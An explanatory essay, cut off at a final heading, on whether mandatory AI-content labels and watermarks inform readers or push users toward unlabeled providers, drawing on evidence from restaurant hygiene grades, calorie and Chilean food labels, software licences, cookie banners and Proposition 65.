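# Do mandatory AI labels change behavior, or move users to unlabeled providers?

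## What a labeling rule asks for and three ways it can turn out

An AI labeling rule is a law or platform policy that requires content made or altered by artificial intelligence to carry some sign of that fact. Governments and platforms began adopting such rules in the 2020s, once almost anyone could afford to use programs that produce text, pictures, sound and video. In Europe the duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). These rules bind companies but leave most of their customers free to go elsewhere, so their effect depends a good deal on how those customers respond.

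The most familiar sign is the visible label, a notice, seen or heard, that AI made or altered the content. For example, Meta has put the line "Imagined with AI" on pictures on Facebook and Instagram since 2024, according to *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026).

A machine-readable mark is a signal in or attached to content that software can detect and people usually cannot. A mark in the content itself is called a watermark. If someone asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to proofread an email, the corrected version comes back with a watermark, as Stan reported in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026). Neither the sender nor the recipient will notice it.

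A watermark can be hidden in a text's choice of words. A language model writes a text piece by piece, and at most points several next words would do. In one simple design, the software uses a secret key to select a new list of half the vocabulary before each word, then makes the model more likely to choose a word from that list. Unmarked text uses listed words about half the time. If a 200-word email contains 140 listed words, chance is a poor explanation, because fewer than one unmarked email in ten million would score that high. A 20-word reply with 14 listed words is very weak evidence, because about one unmarked reply in seventeen would score as high. The program that counts the listed words is called a detector, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it wrongly reports as marked. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) add in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that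 computer code usually takes a weaker watermark than a story does, since code leaves the model fewer acceptable choices.

Provenance metadata is a signed record of how someone made a file, attached to the file itself. The main standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. If a wedding photographer uses an AI tool to remove a stranger from the background, the editing program can attach a record of the change, with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later tampering with the record. But a screenshot of the photo is a new file with no record. Susser and colleagues describe signatures and watermarks as near opposites, because a signature should break when someone alters the document, while a watermark should survive a fair amount of alteration.

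A mark does not always come with a label. The proofread email carries a mark, though the European law exempts that kind of light editing, while a publisher can lawfully run some wholly AI-written articles with no label, Stan notes. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. Somebody first has to run a detector and show the friend the result.

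### The person who picks the tool and the person who wants the label

Suppose an estate agent uses an image generator to add furniture to photographs of an empty flat. The provider is the company that develops the generator, offers it to others and applies the mark. The user is the agent, who chose this generator over its rivals. European law calls a professional user like the agent a deployer. The platform is the property website that carries the pictures. The reader is a person looking for a flat, though the term also covers viewers and listeners.

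The label is meant to inform the flat hunter. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, said "Europeans have a right to know" when the Commission published its guidance on marking. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026) reprints her statement. But the agent chooses the generator, and may well prefer pictures without a label because labeled ones bring in fewer inquiries.

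AI labeling differs from most consumer labeling because the provider's customer and the person who benefits from the label are usually different people. A diner who values calorie counts has some reason to favor restaurants that post them, but competition for AI customers can discourage providers from labeling. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) notes that a provider may have to do the engineering for a watermark and perhaps accept lower quality, while another organization benefits from checking it. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) adds that the first companies to mark their output risk losing users if competitors offer unmarked alternatives. These arguments from incentives give a reason to expect some movement to unlabeled providers, but they don't indicate how much.

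A platform can turn a provider's mark into a visible label, or it can strip the metadata when it compresses an upload. Some platforms have labeling policies (YouTube requires disclosure of realistic AI content, and TikTok applies some labels automatically), but revenue depends mostly on attention. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), YouTube states that disclosure limits neither a video's reach nor its eligibility to earn money. This gives creators one less reason to hide AI use, but it also means that a disclosed AI video competes on the same terms as before unless viewers turn away from it.

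A label adds almost nothing when the user is also the reader. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and then cooks it already knows where the recipe came from. The conflict between user and reader arises when the user passes the content on to someone else.

### Why honest sellers might disclose without a rule

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes an argument that would make labeling laws unnecessary if it applied here. In his example, a seller has a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent, but may not lie. If the seller stays silent, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have claimed at least three. If the seller claims "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, for the same reason. The seller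 gains nothing from silence or vagueness, and so discloses the true number.

Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. In a market with many sellers, this leads to a process economists call unraveling. The best seller discloses to stand apart from the rest, then the second best does so for the same reason, and so on until only the worst is silent.

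In the case of AI, if readers prefer human work, writers who used no AI would say so first, followed by those who used it only for spelling. Eventually, every reader would assume that a machine wrote any article with no statement.

This outcome is not inevitable. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, including that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers want the same thing, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. The first holds up reasonably well for a visible label, since typing a notice takes a few seconds. The second does not, because many readers are indifferent to AI in a weather report but object to it in a condolence letter, and some prefer a good machine translation to a bad human one.

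The biggest problem is proof. Grossman limits the argument to claims that a buyer can check for free after the sale, such as a count of apples. A reader can't check "I wrote this myself" that way. A watermark can show that a particular AI system helped produce a text, but when a detector finds no watermark, AI may still have been used. Watermarks can therefore support an admission of AI use, which few writers are eager to make, but they can't help honest human writers prove what they would gladly tell readers, that they wrote the text themselves.

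Milgrom explicitly makes a related assumption, that the buyer can tell when the seller is concealing something. The apple buyer knows that the seller has counted. A reader of an unsigned product review has no such knowledge and may never wonder whether AI wrote it. Readers may even do the opposite of Milgrom's suspicious buyer and trust unlabeled content more once some content is labeled, a tendency called the implied authenticity effect.

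Susser and colleagues describe the same problem from an engineering perspective. People would hesitate to strip provenance records only if a missing record looked suspicious, and that suspicion would be fair only if human-made content had records too. Such a system would recreate Grossman's market by technical means.

The failure of voluntary disclosure is a reason to consider a mandate. But a mandate might not work either, because to enforce it, a regulator has to find out who used AI.

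### What can happen once the rule applies

A labeling rule informs people when they see the label and some of them change a belief or a choice because of it. For example, someone looking for a flat sees the label on a listing, asks for a photograph of the bare room, and decides not to view the flat.

A rule is ignored when it doesn't change behavior. Providers and users may fail to label, or they may label as required while readers scroll past the labels. The two failures need separate evidence, because counting labels would detect only the first.

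A labeling rule causes displacement when users or sellers switch from providers that follow it to unlabeled providers, whose output carries no label or mark, lawfully or not. Readers may then be worse off than before the rule if they have learned to rely on labels and the riskiest pictures no longer carry them.

A fourth possibility is that sellers change the product because it will carry a label. The agent might rent real furniture, or a food manufacturer might change a recipe before printing its contents on the packet. This can be the best result, because no reader needs to notice anything. But sellers can also game the rule. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that public report cards encouraged some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improved the published figures without improving care. Similarly, a publisher could have an editor skim AI articles just to qualify for an exemption.

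Wu and colleagues model this fourth route formally. Creators on a platform can work without AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and hide it. Each creator's audience values labeled AI content at some fraction of its unlabeled value, and these fractions are spread evenly between zero and one. The platform has an imperfect detector and can fine creators it catches hiding their AI use.

In one example of the model, AI matches human quality at half the production cost. Human production costs half of what an ordinary piece earns, the platform keeps 30 percent of earnings, and the detector is right 60 percent of the time. Viewers value AI content a further fifth less when the platform catches its creator hiding AI use. If creators have no duty to disclose and the platform labels whatever its detector catches, the model predicts that about 40 percent of creators avoid AI. A duty to disclose without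 a fine raises that share to 51 percent, while 26 percent use AI and hide it, and 23 percent use it and disclose it. Once the fine exceeds roughly 11 percent of an ordinary piece's earnings, no creator gains by hiding AI use, so 64 percent avoid AI and 36 percent disclose it.

So the rule can change what people make as well as how many labels they post. In the model, as AI improves, hiding its use becomes more attractive, and a profit-maximizing platform relaxes the fine and eventually drops it. These results describe hypothetical creators who have no rival platform to move to, so we can't use them to judge whether a labeling rule drives people elsewhere.

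The four results can all occur at once, in different groups, and are easy to confuse. If the number of labeled pictures on the property website falls by a third, agents may have gone back to real photographs, or they may have found another generator. Only a study that also tracks the unlabeled pictures could distinguish between the two.

### When a user leaves

The condition for displacement is short. Let L be the harm that the label or mark does to a user, Q the quality that the user would give up by moving to an unlabeled tool, and S the switching cost, which is what the user loses in money, time or habit by changing tools, apart from any difference in quality. The user leaves when

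L > Q + S.

All three costs have to cover the same period. Suppose the label costs the agent $30 a month in lost inquiries, the alternative's poorer pictures would cost $20 a month, and moving would cost a one-time $60 in setup time and an unused subscription. Over three months, the label costs $90 and moving costs $120, so the agent stays. Over a year, the label costs $360 and moving costs $300, so the agent moves. Evidence from the first weeks of a rule may therefore understate displacement, especially among people waiting for a subscription to run out.

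For a hidden watermark, L is roughly the chance that somebody checks, multiplied by the damage if they do. The chance is small when the public has no access to a detector, which is Ball's complaint about the European marks. A student who fears that a university will run a detector faces a much larger L than an office worker who wants tidier emails. L also depends on what the user believes, so someone who wrongly thinks that every colleague can see the mark may leave. For some users L is negative. A news agency, for example, may want its AI graphics marked so that nobody can accuse it of hiding its use of AI.

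Q depends on which tools carry the mark. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic marks Claude's output everywhere, so a user who dislikes the mark can't get the same product without it by switching regions. Bonk (2026) reports in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* that OpenAI announced a watermark for text and code generated in the European Union. When a mark applies only in one region, a user who can work from outside that region can avoid it and keep the same quality.

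A person can also keep a favorite chatbot for ordinary work and use an unmarked one only for the single essay where the mark would be a problem, which makes S very small. Instead of leaving, a user who minds the mark can remove it by rewriting the text or deleting the metadata. If removal is less of a burden than Q + S, the user will stay a customer and the mark will still disappear.

### How much AI content ends up marked

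Put together, these movements determine the marked share of AI output, M:

M = c(1 − d)(1 − r).

Here c is the share of AI output that comes from providers bound by the rule, d is the part of that output that moves to unlabeled providers, and r is the share of the remaining marks that are later lost through deliberate removal or a careless upload. Output from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer, falls outside c unless a bound provider marks it.

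With illustrative values of c = 0.9, d = 0.05 and r = 0.2, M is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.68. Displacement lowers M only slightly in this case. Bringing back every departed user would raise M to 0.72, whereas preserving every mark would raise it to about 0.86.

L is large for people who want to deceive, because the mark threatens their purpose. If 60 percent of their output moves to unlabeled providers, with c and r unchanged, M drops to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.29. The true figure is probably lower, since these people also have more reason than others to strip the marks that remain.

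An average can hide this almost entirely. If deceivers produce 2 percent of AI output, about 68 percent of all output is still marked, even though most of the content that worries lawmakers is unmarked. A study of ordinary users might correctly report that hardly anyone left for unlabeled providers and still be little help in judging the effect on fraud.

d and r are not independent either. Suppose an engineer makes a watermark harder to remove, and r falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Some users who used to strip the mark now leave instead, so d rises from 0.05 to 0.15. M rises only from 0.68 to 0.69, because the increase in d offsets most of the gain from the lower r.

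The formula also applies to a more modest use of watermarks proposed by Susser and colleagues, who want to use them less to prove something about a single text and more to estimate how much AI content an environment holds, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease. If a music service assumes M is 0.68 and finds 68 marked songs, it would estimate 100 AI songs in all. If displacement and lost marks had lowered M to 0.5, the true number would be 136. The count of marked songs would be the same in both cases, so the service would need a separate estimate of how many songs come from tools that leave no mark.

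## Calorie counts and restaurant hygiene grades

Some of the best evidence that mandatory disclosure changes behavior comes from food. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their hygiene grades in the window, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years without showing diners the results. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A card, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant below 70 got a card showing its numerical score.

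Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, treated the new rule as a natural experiment. They combined inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions from across California. The rollout helped them because inspectors arrived at random times, so some restaurants got their cards months before others. The county's 88 incorporated cities could also decide for themselves whether to adopt the rule, so for a while posting was compulsory in some places and optional in others.

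Mandatory posting of hygiene grades raised the average hygiene score by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent. The raw average rose from about 75 to 90, but roughly ten points of that came from changes in how inspectors scored. Optional posting raised scores by 3.25 points, though some restaurants under the optional rule may have been preparing for a mandatory one they expected soon.

Customers also responded to the hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene got better or worse. Afterwards, where posting was compulsory, an A restaurant took in 5.7 percent more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for the average restaurant in the sample. A B restaurant gained 0.7 percent and a C restaurant lost 1 percent. Inspectors had already been collecting the same kind of information, so the card in the window is probably why diners began to act on it.

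Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent where restaurants had to post their hygiene grades and by 13 percent where posting was optional.

Jin and Leslie also noticed that once the cards existed, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Inspectors most likely overlooked a small violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. To check whether kitchens had really improved, the two economists looked at faults that were harder to overlook, such as poor ventilation or too few sinks, because the next inspector would see them too. Points lost for such faults fell by the equivalent of 19 percent. So some of the improvement was probably real, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

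### An outbreak that looked like a success

The food-poisoning result became the best-known part of the study. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) count nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, that have since adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61 percent of the policy debates they identified. The three researchers had also believed the result, but they began to doubt it while designing a randomized trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county, when they found that hospital admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20 percent effect.

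They then collected decades of older data and found that contaminated eggs had spread salmonella through Southern California in the early 1990s, with cases peaking around 1994. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and illness fell for the rest of the decade. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, just after the peak, and compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that the outbreak had mostly not reached. In neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, the reported salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles.

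Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, in which they applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect of these nonexistent grades was a fall of about 24 percent in food-poisoning admissions, close to the 27 percent estimated for Los Angeles from the same data.

Part of the problem was the statistical model. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders as a second comparison, since clean kitchens should not affect conditions such as ulcers. Outside Los Angeles, food poisoning was falling and these other disorders were rising, but the model assumed that both followed the same trend. It averaged them into a nearly flat line, which made the fall in food poisoning in Los Angeles look exceptional. When Ho and colleagues let the trends differ and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison,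 the effect of the grades disappeared.

The result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The corrected model still shows a fall of about 18 percent where posting was mandatory, compared with the rest of California and using the original list of illnesses. Adding campylobacter, one of the two leading causes of bacterial food poisoning, to the list halves that estimate and makes it statistically insignificant.

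In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in neighboring counties too. This defense seems weak, since it's hard to see why a spillover would be twice as large in Orange County as the effect in Los Angeles itself. Ho and colleagues tested for regional spillovers and found no significant ones.

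The reanalysis doesn't rule out an effect of the grades on health. In a working-paper version, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge that their better designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. They also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Overall, there is good evidence that diners paid attention to the cards, fair evidence that restaurants cleaned up, and no reliable evidence that fewer people got sick. Studies of AI labels could easily have the same limitation, measuring a change in clicks or sales without being able to show whether fewer people were deceived.

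### Small changes on the plate, larger ones in the recipe

A calorie count is harder to act on than a hygiene grade because the diner has to interpret a number and may have to give up a dish they like. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a Cochrane systematic review of 25 studies, found that calorie labels have a small effect on choices. Across 16 randomized studies with 9,850 participants, the labels reduced the energy people selected by 1.8 percent, or 11 kilocalories in a 600-kilocalorie meal.

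The reviewers rate this estimate as high-certainty evidence. They are much less confident in the larger estimate for what people actually ate, a reduction of 35 kilocalories or 5.9 percent, because it comes mostly from short laboratory studies. Even the smaller effect could matter across a population. Someone who ate one labeled meal a day and didn't make up the difference elsewhere would avoid about 4,000 kilocalories a year, or roughly two days' food.

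The Cochrane review did not assess how companies respond when they have to print the numbers. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin, Shulkin and colleagues, 2019) examined both consumers and companies, using 60 studies of menus, packages and shelf signs. Labels reduced consumers' calorie intake by 6.6 percent, a less conservative estimate than Cochrane's because many of the studies were not randomized. The effect on products was larger for at least one ingredient, artificial trans fat, which labeling cut by 64 percent. Labeling also cut sodium in products by 9 percent.

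The trans fat figure comes from only three studies, and its confidence interval runs from 38 to 91 percent. But it fits the US experience, where manufacturers substantially reformulated packaged foods to reduce or remove trans fat after labeling became compulsory on January 1, 2006, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality*.

The same meta-analysis found no significant change in the calories, sugar or saturated fat in products, although few studies had measured these. Dariush Mozaffarian, its senior author, pointed out in Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) that trans fat and sodium are additives, which companies may find easier to change than ingredients that are naturally part of the food. For example, a baker can switch oils more easily than reduce the calories in a cake.

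For many businesses, AI is more like the calories than the oil. A shop that uses a chatbot to write 5,000 product descriptions could avoid an AI label by hiring writers, but it chose the chatbot to avoid that expense. This is a reason for caution about Wu and colleagues' model, in which mandatory disclosure leads more creators to work without AI. In their example, human work costs only twice as much as AI work, but the gap is often far larger for routine text and pictures.

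The evidence is mixed on whether labels must be mandatory to change products. Shangguan and colleagues found no significant difference between voluntary and mandatory labels. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a later systematic review, concludes that companies probably reformulate more under mandatory rules, because a voluntary scheme lets them label only their healthier products or those that are easiest to change. However, the review found no study that allows a direct comparison. It also found reductions in trans fat only for labels that endorse healthier products, not for warnings.

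### Chile's warnings on breakfast cereal

Chile is the best place to see how consumers and companies respond to the same rule. Since June 2016, packaged foods there have had to carry a front-of-package warning for each sugar, calorie or other nutritional limit they exceed. In the first stage, the limits for solid foods included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studies breakfast cereal, using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers and nutrition data from before and after the law.

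At a given price, sales of labeled cereals fell by 26 percent relative to sales of unlabeled ones. A shopper who switches from a labeled cereal to an unlabeled one widens this gap by both lowering labeled sales and raising unlabeled sales. If labeled sales fell by 15 percent and unlabeled sales rose by 15 percent, the gap would be 26 percent.

Most of the switching involved cereals that people had misjudged. The economists asked 1,500 people in Argentina, who had not seen the Chilean labels, how much sugar and how many calories they thought each cereal had. Labeled cereals that respondents had thought were low in calories lost about 40 percent of their sales relative to unlabeled ones, and the loss lasted. Cereals that people already knew were high in calories, such as chocolate cereals, had a smaller drop, which faded within six months.

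Meanwhile, companies changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were below it by 2018, and eight of those were almost exactly at the limit. Nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit also dropped below it. The average sugar content of cereal, weighted by sales before the law, fell by 11.5 percent, and the average calorie content fell by 2.8 percent.

To separate the two responses, Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market that combines the value of health, taste and money. If companies had changed nothing, the labels would have given shoppers a benefit worth 1.1 percent of what they spent on cereal. When companies can change both prices and recipes, the benefit rises to 1.8 percent, even though some of the healthier cereals cost more to make. Price changes alone would have slightly reduced the benefit, so the increase comes from the new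 recipes.

Cereal may be a favorable case, since shoppers knew little about its calories. But *Food Labeling Policies*, a wider study of Chilean food by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, found that consumers cut their sugar intake by 9 percent and their calorie intake by 6 percent. They mostly switched to another product of the same kind, and companies reformulated much more in some categories than in others.

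Chilean legislators wanted shoppers to move to unlabeled products. The law applied to every brand of cereal, so a missing warning generally meant that the cereal was under the limits. There were exceptions, such as plain oats, which exceed the calorie limit but carry no warning because they have no added sugar, salt or fat. Moving to an unlabeled AI provider has no such benefit, because the picture is still AI-generated and the viewer no longer has a label to identify it.

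### Why an AI label has less going for it

A hygiene grade is a single letter, and diners all prefer a cleaner kitchen. Leslie warned in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that report cards might not work as well for health insurers, because one customer wants the cheapest plan and another wants the best care at any price. He also expected insurers to aim for the best grade even where the criteria were poor. An AI label can be just as short, but it doesn't rank content, because readers welcome AI in some uses and object to it in others. A restaurant owner with a C also knows what to fix, but a publisher who dislikes an AI label can only use less AI or try to avoid the label.

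The Chilean results suggest that an AI label could have a strong effect on content that people had assumed was made by humans. A label on a realistic photograph of a flood gives viewers information they lacked, while one on a cartoon of a dragon flying a helicopter probably doesn't.

Timing also helped, because a diner sees the card at the door, before ordering. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an online test of the same idea, which researchers ran with Yelp, the restaurant review site, and the city of San Francisco. When Yelp displayed hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. An alert that appeared only for the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent, and a restaurant with an alert became less likely to get a second one. An AI label often appears later, beside a picture already on the screen or above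 an article the reader has already opened. A property website could put labels in its search results, where people are still choosing which flats to view.

Diners read the hygiene card and pay the restaurant, so if they avoid a restaurant with a C, its owner loses money and has a reason to clean the kitchen. People who read AI-generated content usually aren't the AI provider's paying customers. If they avoid labeled content, they may only push those customers toward an unlabeled provider.

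Food sellers also had few ways to avoid the labeling rules. A restaurant can't easily move to another county, and an inspector can enter its kitchen even if the owner objects. Los Angeles paid for about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. A laboratory can likewise measure the sugar in any cereal without the maker's help. But an AI user can change tools in minutes, and nobody has a comparably reliable test for whether AI wrote a text that carries no watermark.

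For a few months, restaurants in some Los Angeles cities received a grade card but did not have to post it, which is closer to conditions in the AI market. An A restaurant there gained only 3.3 percent in revenue, and restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie think diners took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not come yet, because news coverage had led them to believe that posting was compulsory everywhere. Readers can explain a missing AI label even more easily, by assuming that a person made the content.

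## Licence terms, cookie notices and chemical warnings that few people use

Restaurant hygiene grades affected sales because diners looked at them. Many other disclosures fail because few people look at them. A seller can comply with a rule by publishing the required information, but the information affects a purchase only if a buyer notices it, understands it, cares about it and has a better option. Suppose 1,000 people visit an online shop that posts its terms as the law requires. If 20 percent open the terms, half of those understand them, and one in ten of those who understand them decides differently, the rule changes ten purchases. If only two people open the terms, it probably changes none.

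### One or two readers in a thousand

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, which sets out what a buyer may do with the program and who pays if it fails. Most of those who opened it read only a small part.

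A working paper by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), under the same title, describes the method on an earlier sample of 45,091 households and 66 companies. The households had agreed to install a program that recorded every page they visited and for how long. The researchers counted anyone who spent at least a second on a licence page as a reader. The median stay was 29 seconds, though the average retail licence had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read. Of the 3,534 people who started a checkout, only 6 had opened the licence.

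Some economists had argued that low readership does little harm. If a seller can't tell careful buyers from careless ones, it must offer everyone terms the careful ones will accept, so an "informed minority" protects the rest. To test whether such a small minority could do this, Bakos and colleagues put the cost of one valuable promise, a year of maintenance and support, at about 20 percent of the software's price. Suppose 1,000 people buy a $50 program and two of them read the licence. The promise would cost the seller $10,000, while leaving it out would lose at most two sales, worth $100. About one buyer in five would have to read the licence for the promise to pay for itself, far more than the share that did.

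Making the licence harder to miss barely increased readership. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* compared retailers that made buyers click "I agree" beside the licence with retailers that only linked to it. Requiring the click raised readership by about 0.36 percentage points. Opening the page takes almost no effort, so she concludes that people skip the licence because they expect to gain little from reading it.

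A short AI label takes far less effort to read than a licence. How people treat licences is therefore a better guide to how they will treat a detailed provenance record, which they have to open to find out what the AI changed.

### How the design of a cookie banner changes the answer

Notices that interrupt people get more of a response, but the response depends heavily on the design. European websites ask visitors for permission to store cookies, small files that can let companies track a browser from site to site. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen. More accepted tracking when given a yes-or-no choice than when they had to approve each category or company separately. Nudges toward acceptance, such as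 a highlighted button, also had a large effect. The researchers estimated that fewer than one visitor in 1,000 would agree to tracking by outside companies if every option started switched off.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found that removing the opt-out button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The field experiment had only 40 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but an increase is consistent with the German results.

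People's opinions of tracking can hardly depend on where a button is, so a high consent rate is weak evidence that visitors want to be tracked. Websites that earn money from tracking have a reason to choose the banner that gets the most consent. A publisher who worries that an AI label will put readers off has a similar reason to make it small, pale and vague. A rule can limit this by fixing the label's size, wording and position. But an AI label would still be easier to ignore than a cookie banner, because readers don't have to click anything to get past the label.

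### Warnings on almost everything in California

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business that fails to warn can face a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private citizens can sue on the public's behalf and keep a quarter of the penalty.

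A business in California doesn't have to warn people about a chemical if their exposure is low enough. For a chemical that causes cancer, the threshold is one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. But the business has to prove the exposure is below that threshold, which can mean paying for laboratory tests and expert witnesses. A sign costs a few dollars, and the law sets no penalty for an unnecessary one, so many businesses put up the sign without checking whether they need it. Californians see the warnings in parking garages, hotels and furniture shops. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when coffee beans roast. The state exempted coffee the following year.

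A warning that appears almost everywhere carries very little information. Suppose 10 of the 100 products in a shop are risky. If those 10 and 80 of the safe products carry a warning, a product with a warning has an 11 percent chance of being risky, compared with 10 percent for a product picked at random.

AI labels could also end up being used by few people. If a newspaper can be fined for leaving out a label but not for adding an unnecessary one, its lawyers may recommend putting "may contain AI-generated material" at the foot of every page. Readers then couldn't use the label to tell which articles contain such material, even though the newspaper had fully complied.

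Proposition 65 has nevertheless changed some products. In 2008, Frito-Lay and other manufacturers settled a state lawsuit by agreeing to reduce the acrylamide in their potato chips. The pressure came from the state's lawyers and didn't depend on shoppers reading a sign.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied advisers who gain from giving bad advice, as a broker might when recommending a fund that pays commission. In their experiment, one person looked briefly at a jar of coins from a distance. An adviser who had examined it up close suggested a value, and the first person then made a guess. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high.

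The advisers who wanted a high guess suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the advice more when they knew, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18. Informed guessers earned less than uninformed ones, and their advisers earned more.

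Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. The adviser may also feel that a fair warning makes exaggeration acceptable, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these studies often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

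AI labels don't disclose a motive to mislead, so they may not lead to the same exaggeration. Moral licensing is more plausible. An editor who has labeled an article as AI-written might check its facts less carefully, reasoning that readers have been warned. Readers would then be worse off than without the label, unless they became skeptical enough to compensate. In the coin-jar experiment, the guessers didn't become skeptical enough, even though their own money was at stake.

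### The general case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that such failures are typical. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and consumers have to read it, understand it and use it well. They think all three rarely happen together. Many people don't want to study a decision and would rather ask someone they trust.

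Even a person who could master one disclosure can't keep up with all of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of their later book, cites their count of 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. Each new notice takes attention away from the others, but a lawmaker who proposes one has little reason to consider that effect.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure can do harm. A court may be less willing to strike down an unfair contract term if the company disclosed it in the proper form, even if nobody read it. Lawmakers may consider a problem solved and put off stronger rules. In 2014, Ben-Shahar wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

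The evidence doesn't support a verdict that broad. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves accept that the Los Angeles hygiene grades seem to have influenced diners and restaurants, because anyone can understand a single grade. But they expect lawmakers to spoil simple disclosures by adding to them, and this could happen to AI labels too. An "AI-generated" label is easy to understand. Separate labels for generated, assisted, edited and translated content would be more accurate, but fewer readers would learn what they mean.

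Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, also objects in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that company lawyers write much of the fine print people skip, such as Apple's long iTunes terms, to protect the company, without any government asking for it. Unread licences are therefore weaker evidence against mandates than they first appear, since a regulator can at least demand a shorter notice.

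Bubb accepts many of the criticisms but wants regulators to test each disclosure instead of assuming it will fail. He also points out that a notice can work without teaching people anything new. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets can make smoking less appealing even to people who already know the risks, and one study he cites estimated that they reduced the share of Canadians who smoke by 12 to 20 percent. An AI label might similarly make readers warier without informing them, but it might make them equally wary of accurate and inaccurate articles.

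### Journalists, regulators and software as readers

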